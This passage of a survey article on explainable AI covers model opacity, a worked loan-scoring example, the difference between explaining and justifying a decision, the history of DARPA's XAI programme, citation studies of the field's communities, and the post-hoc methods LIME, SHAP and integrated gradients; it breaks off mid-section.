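# Explainable AI as a research field: its approaches, its communities, and the gap between explaining an output and justifying a decision

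## What explainable AI is trying to explain

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Many of these systems give accurate answers, but nobody, including their developers, can follow how they reach them. Banks, hospitals and public agencies still act on the answers, and the people affected want to know why. Computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists all work on the problem, and they disagree about what someone who asks why should be told.

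### Trained models and opacity

In this field, a model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output. The inputs might be the facts on a loan application, and the output an estimate of the risk that the applicant will not repay. The model's parameters are the numbers that fix how much each input counts and how the inputs combine. To produce a trained model, a training program compares the model's outputs with known results, such as which past borrowers repaid, and automatically adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the outputs come close to those results.

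In the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programmers wrote the rules themselves, and a person could trace a conclusion back through them. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) contrasts those systems with neural networks, the family of models that dominates today, whose millions of learned parameters do not correspond to statements about the world. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) puts the upper end at a trillion parameters and notes both that there are too many calculations for anyone to follow and that the individual calculations have no meaning a person could readily state. If a network labels a picture "cat", its designers can print every number that went into the label and still not know why the network produced that label.

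An opaque model, or black box, is one whose computation a person cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because it is kept secret. A company can make even a fairly simple model opaque by concealing it, and *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) includes deliberate concealment in its account of opacity.

Opacity matters because a model can be right for a bad reason. In 2017 researchers found that an image classifier had learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag on the horse pictures. Testing it on more pictures from the same source would not have exposed the fault. The problem is larger with the most capable models. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly, warned that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why general-purpose models behave as they do.

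### A refused loan

A small invented case helps to keep the terms apart. A bank scores each applicant's risk of failing to repay on a scale from 0 to 1:

Risk = 0.2 + 0.2L + 0.2D + 0.2LD

L is 1 if the applicant has a low income and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the applicant has recent defaults, meaning missed repayments on earlier debts, and 0 otherwise. The last term multiplies the two, so it counts only when both are present. The bank refuses any applicant who scores 0.5 or above. Only four results are possible:

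| Applicant | L | D | Risk | The bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate income, no recent defaults | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | lends |
| Low income, no recent defaults | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | lends |
| Adequate income, recent defaults | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | lends |
| Low income and recent defaults | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | refuses |

The applicant has a low income and recent defaults, scores 0.8 and does not get the loan. A real credit model has many more inputs, and a neural network could compute these same four numbers through thousands of parameters. With such a network, the loan officer would see the 0.8 but no formula.

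This case involves an output, a recommendation and a decision, which people conflate when they speak of "the algorithm's decision". The output is the 0.8 that the model computes. If the screen also shows the word "refuse", the bank's software is offering that output as advice, which makes it a recommendation. The decision is the refusal itself, an act by a person or institution that changes someone's situation. Tajouri and colleagues make a similar distinction between decisions, which allocate resources and so change the state of affairs, and recommendations, which only suggest doing so. They add that most so-called decision tools only make recommendations.

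The difference matters because the decision depends on the threshold as well as the model's output. People at the bank chose the threshold of 0.5, which is not part of the model's formula. If they had chosen 0.9, the same output of 0.8 would have led to a loan. Even a perfect explanation of the model would not cover their choice of threshold.

The need for an explanation may also depend more on the decision than on the model. Buijsman discusses the philosopher Scott Robbins's argument that people do not owe each other reasons for everything they do. People must explain why they hit someone, for example, but not why they crave Chinese food. Few people minded that nobody could readily explain the moves of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because no one stood to be harmed by them. A refused loan can harm the applicant, so the need for an explanation is greater.

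### Who asks, and what they ask

At least five parties have an interest in the loan refusal. The applicant is the decision subject, the person whose situation the decision changes. The loan officer is the decision-maker, who decides with the model's help. The officer's colleagues are peers, who are qualified to judge whether the decision was good. The developer built the model, and the regulator supervises the bank. Their questions fall into two groups.

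| Who asks | How did the score arise? | Was the refusal right? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did I score 0.8? What would I have to change to get the loan? | Is it fair to turn me down for this? |
| Loan officer | Which facts drove the score? Does the model work badly for applicants like this one? | Should I follow the recommendation or override it? |
| Officer's colleagues | What did the model contribute, and what did the officer add? | Would a competent lender have refused on these facts? |
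| Developer | Does the model compute what we intended? Is the jump to 0.8 a real pattern in past loans or an accident of the data? | Do refusals like this one seem sensible? |
| Regulator | Which inputs did the model use, and does any of them stand in for ethnicity or sex? | Does the refusal comply with lending and equality law? |

In *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019), system builders ask whether the system works as intended and whether its decisions seem sensible, while people subject to those decisions ask whether they were treated fairly and what they could do differently next time. In *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a rejected loan applicant asks why the lender decided as it did, whether the decision was fair, and what could change the outcome.

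Knowing how a model produced an output does not tell someone whether the decision based on it was justified. If the bank gives the applicant the whole formula, she can work out that either an adequate income or a record clear of recent defaults would have lowered her score to 0.4 and got her the loan. She can still ask why the cutoff is 0.5, or whether a bank should count a low income so heavily against people who have already had trouble with debt. Conversely, she might accept the bank's reasons for refusing risky loans but have no idea how it arrived at 0.8.

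One of the two groups of questions calls for an explanation, which is an account of how or why an output or decision came about. The other calls for a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is right or acceptable, whether or not those reasons produced it. Gyevnar and colleagues take their definition of justification from the computer scientist Tim Miller and illustrate it with a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. The car's software might justify the stop by presenting it as lawful and safe, without describing the mechanism that turned camera images into braking. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, matches the distinction to one lawyers draw between how a public body made a decision and why it did so.

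Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the contrast between explaining and justifying a decision with a similar loan refusal. The lender explains that the applicant's income is below the threshold for covering the monthly instalments, but she may well doubt that the threshold is legitimate. To justify the refusal, the lender must also defend the threshold, for example as part of a credit policy that keeps borrowers from taking on debts they cannot repay. A rationalisation is a justification that someone presents as the explanation when it is not. The lender would be offering one if it had set the threshold only to limit its own losses but told the applicant that it refused her out of concern for her finances.

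In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue that decision subjects normally ask why an outcome is right, while researchers have mostly built tools that show how it arose. Theirs is a position paper and does not measure how often this mismatch occurs. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, based on interviews with 15 practitioners and researchers who work with models that process text. Thirteen gave a purpose that the interviewers classed as explaining in order to justify, such as winning users' trust or complying with regulation. All 15 relied on methods that alter the input and record how the output changes, which can only help explain how the output arose. Eleven found their methods insufficient for their purposes. These findings fit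 Kolářová and Schmude's argument, but 15 interviews cannot settle the matter, and the complaints also concerned computing costs and the lack of agreed tests.

### Terms for describing an explanation

Explanations differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output. For example, the refused applicant's score started from 0.2, and her low income, her defaults and the combination of the two each added 0.2. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour across all inputs. In this model, either problem alone doubles the basic risk, and the two together quadruple it. Readers can easily mistake a local statement for a global one. Low income made a difference of 0.4 for the refused applicant, because with the same defaults and an adequate income she would have scored 0.4 instead of 0.8. For someone without defaults, low income makes a difference of only 0.2. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn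 that most methods in the field will at best produce accounts that are reliable near one case but misleading about the model as a whole.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole computation unaided, and a bank that used the four-term formula itself would have one. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to an opaque model after training. Such a method might feed the bank's network slightly altered applications, record how the score changes, and report which facts seemed to matter. Because the method only approximates the network, its report can be wrong. According to *Justifiability and AI*, some critics dismiss post-hoc explanations as rationalisations.

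That criticism depends on the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, two terms that *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) did much to separate. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Suppose the bank writes to the applicant that it refused her because of her recent defaults. The letter is plausible, since everyone knows that lenders dislike defaults. It is only partly faithful, because an applicant with the same defaults and an adequate income would have got the loan. A letter giving her age as the reason would be wholly unfaithful, because the formula doesn't use age, though some readers might still find it convincing.

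Jacovi and Goldberg ask readers to imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, worse than an unconvincing one, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. They also urge researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, arguing that any explanation simpler than the model must lose something. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both their definitions and their graded view when it discusses how a test could refute an explanation.

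Researchers disagree about the meaning of the field's two most common terms, "interpretability" and "explainability". Some, including Jacovi and Goldberg, use them as synonyms. Others distinguish them, but in different ways. Zhong finds that some researchers consider any interpretable model explainable, while others consider any explainable model interpretable. Gyevnar and colleagues call a simple linear formula interpretable but not yet explainable, because its raw weights mean nothing to a layperson until another method puts them into a suitable form. Practitioners disagree too. Of the 15 experts Dhaini and colleagues interviewed, seven thought the words were interchangeable and the rest said they differ. Below, "explainability" refers to the field's general aim, and "interpretable" describes only a model that a person can follow unaided.

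### Five views of what to offer

Researchers who agree on these definitions can still disagree about what the people in the table should get. The most common approach is to keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc method that estimates what each input contributed, or which changes would have altered the output. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose case against black boxes appears in AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), would rather replace the opaque model with an interpretable one. Other researchers try to work out what the parts of a network compute, or study the explanations a language model gives for its own answers. Mittelstadt and colleagues brought to the field a view from philosophy and the social sciences that an explanation is a selective reply to a particular person's question and is open to follow-up. Philosophers such as Muralidharan and Savulescu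 hold that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend less on seeing how an algorithm works than on understanding why its decision is correct.

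## How the field grew and who works in it

### The name and DARPA's programme

Programs that explain themselves existed before the abbreviation XAI. The developers of MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, had it explain its diagnoses because doctors would not accept them otherwise. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) credits the first use of the abbreviation to *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (2004), by van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso. The 2004 paper describes Full Spectrum Command, a game for training US Army officers to command an infantry company. After a mission, the player could click on a simulated soldier and pick questions about what its platoon had been doing. The software's behaviour was so complex that, without explanations, players might think their orders had no effect or blame the software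 when a mission failed. The 2021 taxonomy traces the idea of a system that is transparent by design further back, to a 1958 proposal by John McCarthy, one of AI's founders.

The term "explainable AI" caught on after DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the US military's research agency. DARPA noted that the most accurate methods, such as deep neural networks, were often the hardest to explain, and suggested three ways to address this. Researchers could change neural networks so that their internal features meant something to people, train interpretable models instead, or experiment on a finished model as a black box and infer a simpler model that behaved like it. For the third approach, DARPA mentioned story-generation techniques that might "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Such explanations could be plausible without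 being faithful to that reasoning.

DARPA wanted to help the end user who depends on a system's advice. Its examples were an intelligence analyst choosing which flagged activity to investigate and a test operator working out how to use an autonomous system in future missions. Both are decision-makers, and neither example involves someone subject to a decision, such as the refused loan applicant. Researchers in the field's largest early effort therefore had little reason to ask what such a person should get.

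DARPA formulated its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* reports that eleven teams built explainable models and interfaces to present the explanations, another team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because of this interest in psychology. A literature review written for the programme, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), has a bibliography of about sixty pages.

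The evaluation plan compared users who received full explanations, partial explanations or none, and added a conventional system as a baseline. Evaluators were to measure users' satisfaction, their mental models of how the system works, their task performance and whether they trusted the system appropriately. In their diagram of the plan, Gunning and Aha say that an explanation "justifies" the system's recommendation, decision or action, which conflates explanation with justification. The measures could show that an analyst understood a recommendation and used it well, but not that there were good reasons for it.

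*Explainable AI (XAI)*, programme manager Turek's slides from the end of the programme, reports 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies, about 10,800 of whom took part unsupervised. People preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and were most useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. These findings are the manager's conclusions rather than measurements, since the slides give no effect sizes and the evaluation report they cite dates from May 2019, two years before the programme ended.

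Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, one of the eleven teams, gave a blunter account in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021). They found that explanations had to fit their setting closely, and that many programs trained by trial and error seemed to perform well but were too brittle to explain. People in their studies formed badly wrong ideas of how an AI worked and often kept them.

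Researchers had meanwhile begun to hold XAI workshops at the main conferences on machine learning, AI and human-computer interaction. The field later got its own meeting, the World Conference on Explainable AI, first held in Lisbon in 2023.

### Counting the papers

Counts of the literature run from about 1,500 papers to more than 20,000, and a count can grow as the search widens. For *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, Alon Jacovi (2023) searched the academic search engine Semantic Scholar for papers with at least two of 20 terms, such as "explainability" and "feature attribution", in the title or abstract. This search found 3,101 papers. Reading lists compiled by other researchers added 766, a hand search of the works these papers cited most added 648, and an automatic search through citations added 709. Removing 25 errors left 5,199. The first search had missed about two in five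 of these papers, many of which may never use the field's name.

Computer science accounts for most of the growth that Jacovi found. In other fields, the biggest jumps came in 2016, 2018 and 2021, and medicine grew exponentially. DARPA's funding cannot have caused the 2016 jump, because the funded work did not begin until May 2017.

In a more recent count, *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026) retrieved 3,000 records from OpenAlex, an open index of research, and kept 1,521 from 2016 to 2025. Output rose steeply after 2020 and was highest in 2023 and 2024. The 2025 figure is lower because the index was incomplete. Exactly 3,000 records looks more like a download limit than the number of matching papers, so the trend is more informative than the total. Shrinivasa and colleagues also cite a study of 4,781 papers from the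 database Scopus and another of 13,961 from Web of Science. The second study found that output grew by about 62% between 2023 and 2024. A survey by Suh and colleagues covers 18,254 papers.

These studies used different databases, search terms and exclusion rules. A search for any paper with the word "explainability" in its abstract will return far more results than one that requires two matching terms, and neither will find papers that describe the same problem in other words. None of the totals covers the whole field, but they all show that it grew quickly after about 2018.

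### The communities

The people who write these papers disagree about what XAI is. According to Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, machine learning researchers see it as a set of techniques, while policymakers see it as a way of auditing algorithms. They find a weakness in each of three communities. Machine learning researchers have useful techniques but pay too little attention to evaluating them and getting them adopted. Specialists in human-computer interaction, who study how people use software, oversimplify the organisations in which those people work. Policymakers ask for accountability without enough technical detail.

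The field has more than these three communities. Each community has a typical audience and standard of success, though many researchers belong to more than one.

| Community | Typical venues | Audience in mind | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | ICML, NeurIPS, IJCAI | Developers and other researchers | A method that works on many models and does well on automatic tests |
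| Statistics | Journals such as *Annals of Applied Statistics* | Analysts who build and check models | An accurate model that a person can read |
| Human-computer interaction | CHI, Intelligent User Interfaces | The person using the system | Users who do their task better and rely on the system appropriately |
| Psychology | Journals such as *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* | Anyone who gives or receives explanations | A tested theory of what people accept as an explanation and learn from it |
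| Philosophy | Journals such as *Philosophy & Technology* | Other philosophers, and people who design or regulate AI | A sound account of what an explanation is and who is owed one |
| Law | Law reviews, the FAccT conference | Courts, regulators and decision subjects | A decision that the person affected can contest and a court can review |
| Medicine and other applied sciences | Each science's own journals | Clinicians, engineers and scientists | Better diagnoses or predictions, for reasons that fit what the science knows |
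| Argumentation and symbolic AI | The KR and COMMA conferences | Someone who may dispute a conclusion | A chain of reasons that a person can follow and attack |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Blogs and forums, more recently ICML and NeurIPS | Researchers worried about the safety of advanced models | An internal mechanism that accounts for a behaviour and holds up when researchers alter it |

The field's research communities overlap. DARPA cited a short list of rules for predicting strokes, which Rudin and colleagues had published in a statistics journal, as one example of an interpretable model. Researchers in argumentation, who program computers to weigh reasons for and against a claim, continue the older tradition of expert systems.

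The difference in standards that matters most for justification is whether an explanation must describe the model's workings. A lawyer or a philosopher could accept good reasons for refusing a loan even if those reasons revealed little about the model. Researchers in machine learning and mechanistic interpretability would consider the same explanation a failure, because they aim to find out what the model did.

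### Why mechanistic interpretability grew up apart

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a neural network produce its behaviour, which makes it part of XAI by subject. In 2016 DARPA listed a method by Zeiler and Fergus for visualising the layers of an image-recognition network among the first steps towards explainable networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the same work in the history of mechanistic interpretability. But for several years, mechanistic interpretability researchers had their own forums, funders and vocabulary.

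*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) calls the separation a historical accident. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. At the time, most researchers who studied image-recognition models used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an output, and doubts about these maps were growing. Olah wanted a name that distinguished his own work on circuit analysis, which traces how connected parts of a network carry out a task and was new in image recognition. In 2021 his group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, where other researchers had been analysing the insides of networks since about 2016. The group did not engage with these researchers, who already had a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, and, from 2020, a track at their main conference.

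The two groups also differed in their motives and habits. Many of the newcomers came from outside the study of language, or from outside machine learning, and joined the field because they believed that language models might threaten human existence and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing at all because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many in the older group did not know this community existed. When its papers began to appear at academic conferences, established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools, and Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, objected that one paper ignored about five years of relevant work.

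Funding and students then drew the older group towards the new name. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that by 2024 "mechanistic" could mean a search for causal mechanisms, any study of a model's internals, any work by members of the newer community, or all interpretability research. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, counted one technique as mechanistic but not the paper he credited with introducing it.

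This history comes largely from the older community, since Saphra and Wiegreffe cite their own earlier papers as part of its work. The split they explain, among people who study language models, is also narrower than the split from XAI as a whole. A difference in audience probably matters more for the wider split. A circuit diagram may help a safety researcher who wants to know whether a model could behave dangerously later, but be useless to DARPA's analyst, who needs to know whether to follow a recommendation today.

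Later accounts describe the two sides moving closer but disagree about how far. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) finds that the clash led to a productive dialogue, but that academics have not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic". Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, write that scattered communities increasingly converged under the term. Their survey treats saliency maps and circuit analysis as parts of one subject.

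### Who cites whom

Citations give a rough measure of how much the communities read one another. Jacovi used the fields that Semantic Scholar assigns to papers to compare citations in both directions. Computer science papers on XAI cite psychology and mathematics papers on XAI more often than the reverse. Computer science and engineering cite each other about equally. Researchers in the other fields Jacovi compared, including medicine, overwhelmingly cite computer science and receive few citations in return. XAI papers in psychology, philosophy and business have few readers outside XAI, while those in biology, engineering and law have the most.

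When computer scientists do cite other fields, they often cite the same few works. Ten papers account for 32% of their citations to philosophy, and a single article, "Accountable Algorithms", accounts for 44.4% of their citations to law. The law figure probably reflects very few citations, since the percentages in Jacovi's list of law papers are consistent with a total of only 54, 24 of them to this article.

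The field labels are also unreliable. Two of the ten "psychology" papers that computer scientists cite most are technical studies of neural networks, and a well-known article on the European "right to explanation" is labeled mathematics. Tim Miller's survey of what the social sciences know about explanation is labeled computer science, so a computer scientist who learns psychology from it and cites it is not counted as citing psychology. The figures may therefore understate how much ideas spread between fields, though they still suggest that few computer scientists read the legal literature directly.

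Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, divided the literature by citation patterns rather than field labels. They started from Jacovi's collection and added every paper that cited, or was cited by, more than one paper in it. This gave them 20,604 papers, the oldest from 1889, and 306,668 citations. For each year, they built a network of everything published so far and used an algorithm to find groups of papers that cite one another heavily. Linking the groups from year to year produced 435 research areas with a median size of 50 papers. Of these, 163 had dissolved by 2023, usually because later work in many other areas had absorbed their papers.

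To measure the contact between two areas, they divided the number of citations by the number possible:

Contact = citations from area A to area B ÷ (papers in A × papers in B)

The contact between two areas is the share of possible citations between their papers that were actually made. If one area has 50 papers and the other has 40, there are 2,000 possible citations, so 40 actual ones give a contact of 2%. By this measure, recent areas make limited use of the statistics, psychology and computer science that linked the field together between 2000 and 2010. The amount varies even within a topic. For example, work on discrimination and fairness cites the older methods more than work on hate speech or gender bias does.

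Cunningham and Greene then identified the areas with the least total contact. The five lowest include COVID-19 diagnosis from chest images, with 296 papers, and environmental research on soil, water and nitrous oxide, with 107. They connect this isolation with poor results. A review of COVID-19 imaging models had found none fit for clinical use because of methodological flaws, and a study in atmospheric science had found that explanations went wrong when a model's inputs were strongly correlated. Two cases cannot show that isolation caused the faults. The first area on the list, feature selection (choosing which inputs a model should use), is a standard topic in machine learning. The COVID-19 area had citation links with 165 other areas, although these links were sparse for its size.

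Cunningham and Greene's search for missing links is more informative, because it compares the actual contact between two areas with the contact predicted by a statistical model. The model used the similarity of the papers' texts and how similarly the two areas cited everyone else. Cunningham and Greene recorded a gap where actual contact fell far below the prediction. Some gaps separate methods from their possible applications. For example, researchers on counterfactual explanations, which state what change to the input would have altered the output, had less contact than expected with researchers on brain-tumour images. Other gaps separate areas with nearly the same subject, such as two that both apply deep learning to medical images. The brain-tumour area also had a gap with an area on scientific explanation and understanding, which is likely to interest philosophers and psychologists.

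One of the two studies grew out of the other, so they are not independent. Both are biased towards computer science, influential papers and papers that use the field's own keywords. They probably undercount mechanistic interpretability, because much of its early work appeared on forums. Citations are also an imperfect record of what researchers read, since they may cite papers they haven't read or learn from work they never cite. Jacovi's data end in December 2022 and Cunningham and Greene's in November 2023, so neither study covers 2024, one of the two busiest years in Shrinivasa and colleagues' count.

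## Explaining an opaque model after it is trained

The bank could leave its neural network unchanged and run a separate program on it to find out why the network gave the refused applicant 0.8. Methods that work this way are called post-hoc. The best known date from 2016 and 2017, and researchers have been correcting them and speeding them up since.

### The case for leaving the model alone

Supporters of this approach start from accuracy. Like DARPA, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noted that the most accurate models are often the hardest to interpret. Growing datasets, they added, had increased the benefits of complex models, so choosing a simple linear model for its readability meant giving up more. For a bank, lower accuracy means refusing more people who would have repaid and lending to more who will not. A post-hoc method lets the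 bank keep the more accurate model and still give the applicant an explanation.

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) measured the loss of accuracy in one case. An earlier technique for showing which part of a picture a network relied on worked only if engineers first rebuilt and retrained the network. On a standard image test, the rebuilt network's first choice was wrong 33.4% of the time, against 30.4% for the original. Their technique, Grad-CAM, needs no rebuilding, so the network loses no accuracy. A three-point loss on one image test is weak evidence about credit data, and Cynthia Rudin disputes that an interpretable model has to be less accurate.

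A method that treats the model as a black box also works on any model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) required this of LIME, their method for listing the words or image regions that contributed most to an output. A developer can use the same tool to compare different types of model, and it will still work on types not yet invented. Ribeiro and his colleagues tried such a comparison with two programs that sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christian and atheist. On messages from the same groups, one program was right 94.0% of the time and the other 88.6%. On web pages collected separately, the first fell to 57.3% and the other to 69.0%, so a developer who looked only at the usual test would have picked the worse program.

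The explanations showed that the program with the higher test score relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them in the atheism category. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning mostly picked the better program when they saw the two programs' explanations side by side.

Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a deliberately bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students looked at the same pictures twice and there was no comparison group, so the second look may account for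 some of the change, but probably not most of it.

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) mentions that risk analysts, who must approve a model before a company uses it, want such checks, as developers do. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list four reasons for explaining a model: to justify its decisions, to control it, to improve it and to discover something new. The snow experiment shows how a post-hoc explanation can help to control and improve a model, but not whether it can justify a decision.

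### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It relies on the fact that a curved surface looks almost flat from close up. A network's output may depend on its inputs in a very complicated way, but a simple linear formula may still imitate it well for cases close to the one in question. LIME finds such a formula in four steps:

1. It divides the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of a photograph.
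2. It makes many altered copies by leaving out words or greying out patches at random, and records the model's output for each copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. It fits a linear formula to the weighted results, using only a few of the parts. The coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

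Here f(z) and g(z) are the outputs of the opaque model and the simple model for an altered copy z. The weight π(z) is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between the copy and the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as d grows. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues used it to rule out any formula with more than a chosen number of terms.

The loan model has only four possible applicants, so LIME would not need to sample. If an applicant's weight halves with each fact that differs from the refused applicant's, the best linear formula is about 0.11 + 0.33L + 0.33D.

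| Applicant | Weight | Model's score | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income and recent defaults | 1 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| Low income only | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| Recent defaults only | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.11 |

The applicant would learn that her income and her defaults counted equally, each adding about 0.33 to her score, but not that the two problems reinforce each other, because a linear formula has no term for that. This omission can cause errors near the threshold. If the bank refused everyone who scored 0.42 or more, the fitted formula would wrongly predict a refusal for someone with only one of the problems.

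The slopes also depend on the weights. If all four applicants count equally, each slope is 0.3. If almost all the weight goes to the refused applicant and the two people who differ from her in one fact, each slope is close to 0.4. The bank's model does not determine which weights are right. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that some models are too irregular for a linear formula to describe, even near a single case, and they suggest telling the user how well the formula fits.

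### SHAP and the choice of baseline

Lundberg and Lee objected that the designers of LIME had picked its weights by rule of thumb. Their alternative, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. In SHAP, the inputs are the participants and the model's output is what they divide. The share of input i is

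φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. There are n inputs, |S| of them in S. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in the output from adding i to S. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. SHAP thus adds the inputs one by one in every possible order and averages the change each one makes.

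Low income and the defaults can be added in only two orders. The baseline applicant, who has neither problem, scores 0.2, and an applicant with both scores 0.8. In either order, the first input adds 0.2 to the score and the second adds 0.4. Each input therefore adds 0.3 on average, and the two shares add up to 0.6, the difference between 0.8 and 0.2.

Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the total meets four conditions:

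- The shares add up to the whole difference.
- Inputs with the same effect in every combination get equal shares.
- An input that never changes the output gets nothing.
- If one model is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs.

Lundberg and Lee adapted this result to explanations. They required that the baseline score and the shares add up to the model's output (local accuracy), and that an input missing from the original case get no share (missingness). If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that input's share must not fall (consistency). Among methods that explain an output by adding up contributions, only Shapley values meet all three.

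The theorem does not determine the baseline, and the shares depend on which baseline is chosen. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with someone who also has a low income but no recent defaults, and who scores 0.4. Her income now gets a share of 0, because it is the same as the baseline's, and her defaults get 0.4. Both sets of shares are correct. Shares of 0.3 and 0.3 explain why she scored worse than an applicant with no problems, and shares of 0 and 0.4 explain why she scored worse than other people with low incomes. She therefore needs to know the baseline to interpret her shares. A bank that wanted to hide how much it relies on income could choose the low-income baseline without reporting any false numbers.

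Analysts often start from an average over many past cases. Tajouri and colleagues give an invented example in which the average score is 0.4. Low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1, for a total of 0.8.

When inputs are correlated, users of SHAP must also choose how it fills in missing facts. Suppose that another bank's model ignores income and gives a score of 0.8 to anyone with recent defaults and 0.2 to everyone else. Half of the bank's customers have both a low income and recent defaults, and the other half have neither. The average score is 0.5, so a customer who scores 0.8 has a difference of 0.3 to divide between income and defaults. The interventional version of SHAP draws a missing fact at random from all customers, whatever the known facts are. It gives defaults the whole 0.3 and income nothing. The conditional version draws the missing fact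 only from customers who share the known facts. It gives income and defaults 0.15 each, because anyone who knows a customer's income can work out whether there were defaults.

A developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses needs the interventional version, since the conditional one can credit an input the model ignores. But the interventional version tests the model on people unlike any of the bank's customers, such as someone with defaults and an adequate income. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) warn that models are notoriously bad at such unfamiliar cases, and that models that fit the same data equally well can disagree about them. LIME has the same weakness because it also runs the model on artificial inputs.

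Exact Shapley values take too long to compute when a model has many inputs. Two inputs have four combinations, but 20 have more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP samples some combinations and fits a linear formula to them, as LIME does, but with weights that make the slopes equal Shapley values. These weights force the formula to match the baseline's score and the applicant's exactly. In the loan example, the formula must give 0.2 for someone with neither problem and 0.8 for someone with both, so the two slopes must add up to 0.6. Slopes of 0.3 each best fit the two cases in between. The difference between LIME's 0.33 and SHAP's 0.3 comes entirely from the weights.

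### Gradients for images and text

A photograph has many thousands of pixels, so rerunning a large network for every combination of them is infeasible. A faster approach uses gradients, which the software that trains neural networks can calculate quickly. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly. An early method, gradient saliency, calculates this rate for every pixel and displays the results as a map of the picture.

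Gradient-based saliency misses an input's contribution where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, so the method gives the input no credit, even though the output would have been 0 if the input had been 0.

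Their remedy, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and adds up the gradients along the way:

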